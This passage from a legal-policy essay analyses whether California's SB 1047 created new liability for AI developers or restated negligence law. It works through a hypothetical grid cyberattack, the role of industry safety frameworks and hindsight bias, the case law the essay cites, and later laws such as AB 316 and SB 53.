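The developer would probably lose on this point unless it had written down a good technical explanation before the release. It could hardly argue that the misuse was unforeseeable, because its own protocol had anticipated it. Courts may struggle with foreseeability when autonomous systems behave unpredictably, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a later bill on AI liability, but this case involves misuse by people.

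A third claim, that the developer released a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, is less certain. The attack proves that the model could be misused in this way, but not that the risk looked unreasonable on the day of release. The court would also have had no statutory list of factors for deciding that question, because the four factors applied only to reasonable care.

For a penalty based on computing cost, the Attorney General would also have to show either that the violation caused harm or that it was an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The second option might cover releasing the model without the grid test, depending on how the court read "imminent". To prove that skipping the test caused the damage, the Attorney General would have to show that:

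- the test would have revealed the danger;
- the developer would have responded with a fix, or a delay, that stopped this attack;
- the attackers would not have succeeded anyway with another model or with no model.

If the chances of the three steps are 70, 80 and 90 percent, each taking the earlier steps as given, the chance of all three is 50.4 percent, barely above the "more likely than not" standard of most civil cases. If the last figure falls to 80 percent because a rival's model was nearly as capable, the combined chance is 44.8 percent. Courts don't normally multiply probabilities like this, and a judge might be satisfied that each step was likely. But the argument about causation could fail even if everyone agreed that the developer had been careless, and the penalty would then depend on imminent risk. An injunction requiring the developer to run the test would not need proof of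 these steps.

The developer might dispute whether this was a critical harm. A cyberattack qualified only if the model conducted it or provided "precise instructions" for it, so general advice on network security would not be enough. This dispute would affect the claims about safeguards and release, which concern the risk of critical harm, but not the claim about the unimplemented protocol, where any property damage caused by the violation was enough for a penalty.

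### Hindsight, custom and a handful of competitors

After a disaster, the precaution that would have prevented it looks obvious. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people to judge whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those who judged the risk in advance thought the precaution was justified, but more than half of those who learned that a flood had happened thought the city was negligent for not taking it. A court looking at the skipped grid test would face the same temptation to judge in hindsight.

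The bill's record-keeping rules partly address the risk of judging a developer in hindsight. Records of the tests, their results and the company's own risk assessment would date from before the harm, or at least from before the lawsuit. They would help a developer that made a defensible decision and wrote down its reasons, though a judge's reading of them could still be influenced by knowing the outcome.

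The lack of settled practice was a stronger objection in 2024. Courts often consider what others in the same business do, but few companies had built models near the bill's threshold, and their tests were new. The Assembly Privacy Committee's staff replied that the required risk assessments broadly matched what these developers "already claim to implement". But those claims were weaker evidence than a record of actual practice, and outsiders had little means of checking them.

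Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, as the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) describes. A developer must also explain how its framework incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. A court could now compare several of these documents to see whether one company had left out something that all the others do.

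The frameworks may be too weak to serve as a standard. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve of them against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. The criteria come from risk management in other safety-critical industries, and a court would not have had to accept them as the measure of reasonable care. But if the criteria are roughly right, a developer could have been "comparable" or "superior" to its competitors and still have managed risk poorly.

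In the negligence case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug companies supplied them at the time. Under that reasoning, a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. SB 1047 left room for the same finding about AI developers by making the comparison with competitors only one factor.

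That is harder to apply to AI. Radios were cheap and known to work, while experts still disagree about which AI safety tests predict real danger. Competitors can also lower each other's standards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, although it promises to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. If several companies had such a clause, one careless release could weaken the benchmark for all of them.

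Published frameworks can already be used to check whether a company did what it promised, and they make it easier to spot a developer that is far behind the rest. They are a poor guide to whether the industry as a whole is careful enough. To judge that, a court would have needed standards from someone other than the companies, and NIST's guidance would have been the obvious starting point.

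## Whether the bill created new liability or restated negligence law

After August 2024, SB 1047 contained a duty of reasonable care, which is the basic duty of negligence law and already applied to AI developers. Supporters therefore argued that the bill mostly spelled out existing obligations. Opponents argued that it would make developers liable for other people's crimes. Although the standard of care was mostly the existing one, many of the provisions the bill attached to it were new.

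### Negligence law without the bill

California's general negligence rule, Civil Code § 1714(a), makes people responsible for injuries they cause by "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or themselves, and it has no exception for software. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed it as existing law in April 2024.

An injured person who sues for negligence has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Super Lawyers' *Liability and Risk Management*, a guide for the general public, applies these elements to AI: the developer must have had a duty to take reasonable precautions and failed to take them, and that failure must have been the actual and reasonably foreseeable cause of an injury.

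Duty is the hardest of these to predict. Section 1714 creates a presumption that people owe each other a duty of care, but judges can make exceptions for whole categories of cases. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find its traveling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to reach him forced another driver off the road. The California Supreme Court upheld the station's liability because its contest created a foreseeable risk of reckless driving. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the same court accepted that a worker could foreseeably carry COVID-19 home from a job site, but held that employers owed no duty to workers' households, mainly because the potential liability was so large. After an AI catastrophe, the victims' lawyers would cite *Weirum* to argue that the developer owed them a duty, and the developer's lawyers would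 cite *Kuciemba* to argue for an exception.

Recovery in negligence depends on the type of loss too. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the court held that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income in negligence if they had suffered no injury or property damage. If a cyberattack shut down a power grid, much of the $500 million in damage might be lost income of this kind, which businesses probably could not recover in negligence.

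Product liability law could make a developer liable for a defective model without proof of carelessness, if a court treated the model as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia when picking mushrooms, ate poisonous ones, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court applying California law held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The court suggested in passing that software might be a product. A chatbot that gives someone dangerous instructions conveys ideas, as a book does, but it is also software.

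Dean Ball, a policy writer, argued in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that tort liability applies unless a law removes it, and that no law removes it for software in general. Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for their users' posts, does not cover all software. Ball is right that no law gives software general immunity, but a victim would still have to persuade a court that the developer owed a duty of care.

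### What the committee's staff wrote

Merrilees and Larson discussed existing liability in two sentences of the July 1 analysis, which CalMatters reproduces. After noting that the bill gave injured people no right to sue, they wrote that existing law on personal injury and property damage "would seem flexible enough" for them to recover damages. They added that "at least in theory" someone could sue a developer who negligently, recklessly or intentionally caused an injury through the use of a covered model. They cited no case about software, and their list of existing laws omits § 1714.

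They argued that victims would probably have a remedy outside the bill. They took no position on whether the bill's own duties restated negligence law. At that stage, the duty was still to provide "reasonable assurance".

An earlier version of the bill is better evidence of what the drafters expected. According to the Senate committee, the bill in March required the Frontier Model Division to propose jury instructions for lawsuits by people harmed by a covered model's dangerous abilities. The bill itself gave those people no right to sue, so the drafters apparently assumed that they would sue under ordinary tort law and that juries would need help. By June, the instructions were instead for cases about violations of the bill's own requirements.

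### The exchange at the hearing

On July 2, Wiener told the committee that "AI developers can get sued today" by anyone their model harms, whatever the model's size. If someone used a model to burn down a building, he said, the victims could sue both the arsonist and the developer, and the courts would resolve the claims. According to CalMatters' transcript, he called the bill's liability "profoundly more narrow" than tort law because only the Attorney General could enforce it. Gandhi, speaking for Encode Justice, said the bill put industry best practices into law in a way that "clarifies and reinforces existing law".

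Bennett, for the Chamber of Commerce, compared the bill to requiring the designer of a powerful engine to certify that nobody could use it to build an unreasonably dangerous car, and then holding the designer automatically liable for what happened. She said this would "upend traditional product liability law". Wiener replied that a pilot who crashes a plane into a building is responsible, but the manufacturer still has to follow safety rules when designing the plane. He also said he had refused requests to make developers strictly liable, meaning liable even if they had been careful.

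Kalra, the chair, asked about openly released models. Wiener answered that victims could already sue an open-source developer, who would contest the case in "a developing area of the law". This claim was more cautious and more accurate than his opening one.

Patterson then asked why the state needed to add anything for the Attorney General if people could already sue. Wiener answered that the bill "defines a responsibility" to do the testing, which would make harm and lawsuits less likely. This was a good reason for the bill, but in giving it Wiener also conceded that the bill added a duty.

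Both sides described the July text inaccurately. It did not make developers automatically liable for harm, and the certificate that Bennett objected to covered the developer's compliance, not the model's future behavior. Wiener told Patterson that a developer would face a lawsuit only if it had neglected its duties and a catastrophe had followed, but the July text allowed the Attorney General to seek the full penalty even when nobody had been hurt.

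His comparison with tort law was also a little misleading. The bill's liability was narrower in who could sue and which models it covered, but it would have applied on top of tort law, so it could only have increased a developer's total exposure.

### The case that the bill restated existing law

Legal scholars gave Wiener his best support. CNAS's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), also published in Lawfare, explains that companies owe a general duty of reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty does not depend on a contract, so it protects people who have never used the model. Developers that are negligent in building, storing or releasing a system may already have to pay for the physical harm and property damage it causes.

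Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey reached a similar view in RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer for developers and policymakers. They thought developers had considerable exposure to liability, especially if they fell short of the industry's best safety practices. But they found it uncertain how courts would treat misuse by third parties, and expected that states might differ.

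The bill's text fits this reading. In the enrolled version, § 22608 made the bill's duties cumulative with duties under other law and preserved existing rights and remedies. The bill gave injured people no new right to sue. If a developer released a dangerous model without testing it and thousands of people were hurt, most of the resulting claims would have been ordinary tort claims, with or without SB 1047. Much of the "untenable" risk that the Chamber complained about therefore already existed.

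### The case that the liability was new

Negligence law compensates people for injuries, so carelessness that injures nobody is not grounds for a claim. SB 1047 required precautions before training and before release, and a developer that skipped them broke the law immediately. Consumer Watchdog wrote that, before the August amendments, the Attorney General could "sue for negligence before a catastrophic event occurred". However, a lawsuit that doesn't depend on an injury is not a negligence suit in the usual sense and is closer to enforcing a factory safety code.

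The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm also went further than negligence law. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wrote in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that plaintiffs must identify a reasonable course of action that would have prevented their injury. He argued that not building or deploying the system does not count under current law. If a model remained dangerous after its developer took every known precaution, a victim would have trouble naming anything the developer should have done differently under negligence law, whereas SB 1047 would have required the developer not to release it.

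Weil wanted a bigger change than SB 1047 offered. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compared frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities for which people must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. The bill's central duties were about care and risk, and it did not make developers liable for all harm their models caused regardless of how careful they had been.

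Industry's main complaint was that the bill made developers responsible for other people's conduct. Y Combinator argued that the people who misuse language models should bear the responsibility, not developers. The Chamber's coalition objected in August to liability for "failing to foresee and block any harmful use of their models by others". That overstates the bill, which covered only critical harms, but developers did have to plan for criminals and for people who modified their models. Negligence law sometimes requires this too, as in the radio station case, but a judge decides that case by case after the harm, whereas the bill settled it in advance.

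Open-source developers faced the greatest risk, because they cannot monitor or withdraw copies that other people have downloaded. The enrolled text may have protected them more than its drafters intended. Its definition of a "covered model derivative" included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for a few thousand dollars, which is a much more likely way for a model to be misused. The July definition had no minimum cost, so the exclusion looks like a drafting mistake. The original developer would still have had to test how modification could make its model more dangerous, and the Attorney General could have argued that the original model materially enabled the harm.

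### Comparing the elements

| Element | Negligence law | SB 1047, enrolled text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Presumed, but courts can make exceptions | Written duty to guard against critical harm | Clearer; new wherever a court would have made an exception |
| Breach: level of care | Reasonable care | Reasonable care, with four factors to consider | Same standard, somewhat clearer |
| Breach: protocols, audits and reports | Usually just evidence of how careful the developer was | Required in themselves | New |
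| Breach: releasing the model | Hard to prove if the developer took all known precautions | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | New |
| Causation: misuse by others | Depends heavily on foreseeability | Covers harms the model "materially enabled" | Clearer |
| Causation: the violation itself | Must have caused the injury | Must have caused harm or be an imminent risk for the large penalty; not required for an injunction | Partly the same |
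| Damage | Required | Not required for an injunction, or for the large penalty if there is an imminent risk | New |
| Plaintiff | The injured person | The Attorney General | New |

The July version was further from negligence law than the late August version. It required reasonable assurance, and its large penalty did not depend on harm or imminent risk. Wiener's argument was therefore weaker when he presented it to the committee than it would have been in late August.

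The first row is probably the most important. If California courts would have recognized a duty anyway, the bill mainly added inspections and fines to an obligation developers already had. If they would have followed *Kuciemba* and found no duty, the bill would have made developers answerable to the state for conduct that carried no liability under tort law. Nobody could know in 2024 which way the courts would rule, because no California appellate court had decided whether a developer owes a duty to the victims of a catastrophe involving its model.

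### Using a violation in a private lawsuit

The absence of a private right of action would not have kept SB 1047 out of private lawsuits. Under § 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if:

- the defendant violated a statute;
- the violation caused death or injury to a person or property;
- the injury resulted from the kind of event the statute was meant to prevent;
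- the victim belonged to the group the statute was meant to protect.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

Suing the developer that skipped the power-grid test in its own protocol would be easier under the bill for the family of a hospital patient who died in the blackout. Without the bill, the family would need experts to persuade a jury that a reasonable developer would have run the test. With it, they could show that § 22603(a)(4) required the developer to implement its protocol as written and that it had not, and the developer would then have to explain why it skipped the test.

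Even with the presumption, the family would have had to establish a duty of care and prove that skipping the test caused the death. California courts generally treat § 669 as a rule about proving breach, so the duty would have had to come from another source, usually § 1714. The presumption would also have applied only to the kind of event the bill was meant to prevent. Someone harmed by a chatbot's bad medical advice could not have used it, even if the developer had skipped the same test.

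The developer could plausibly have argued that a presumption of negligence would give adherence to the protocol more weight than the Legislature intended, because section 22606(b) made it "relevant but not conclusive" in deciding whether a developer took reasonable care. The family could have answered that section 22608 preserved existing remedies and that a rebuttable presumption is not conclusive either. It is hard to predict which side a court would have taken.

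Only the Attorney General could seek the bill's penalties, but California's Unfair Competition Law also offered private parties a way to sue over violations. It lets people who have lost money or property through an unlawful business practice sue, often even when the law that was broken gives them no right to do so. They can get an injunction or their money back, but not damages. A business that had paid for access to a covered model might have sued after learning that the developer had skipped an audit, but it would have had to show that the violation cost it money.

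The bill's documentation requirements might have helped victims more than either rule. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the practices of frontier AI companies as often highly opaque, and a plaintiff who cannot see what a developer did will struggle to prove that it was careless. The enrolled text required developers to publish redacted protocols and audit reports and to keep test records that a plaintiff could demand in a lawsuit. Oakland Privacy had also wanted the Frontier Model Division to provide or coordinate expert witnesses for civil suits, which would have helped with one of the largest costs of suing.

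### Liability since the veto

Courts have begun to apply ordinary tort law to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue negligence and product liability claims over her teenage son's suicide. The judge treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the ruling. The ruling supports Wiener's claim that people can sue developers, but it concerned a company's own app and one of its users. It did not decide what a developer owes to strangers when a criminal uses its model to help attack them.

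The American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024, with Ramakrishnan among those working on it. In The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute's director, Diane Wood, called the legal questions "increasingly complex and pressing". The Institute is best known for its Restatements, which summarize established case law, but for AI it chose to write "Principles", a form it addresses to courts when an area has little established law. This choice is some evidence that SB 1047 could not simply have restated the law on AI harm, although the bill's general standard of care was familiar.

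California has since changed its tort law slightly. AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Organization for Social Media Safety sponsored the bill, Chamber of Progress and TechNet opposed it, and the Assembly Judiciary Committee passed it 12–0. The law applies to private suits and to models of any size, so it reaches many more cases than SB 1047 would have. But it removes only one defense. Developers can still dispute causation and argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, and the plaintiff still has to establish a duty.

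The March 2025 version of SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, went in the opposite direction. It would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The Attorney General would have designated the certifying bodies. Such immunity is valuable only if developers already have some liability, so the proposal fits Wiener's account of existing law better than the view that SB 1047 created the risk of liability.

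SB 53 leaves liability for harm to the courts, but a private plaintiff might still use it. It requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so if the skipped test was in the developer's framework, the family in the blackout example could make much the same argument under § 669 today.
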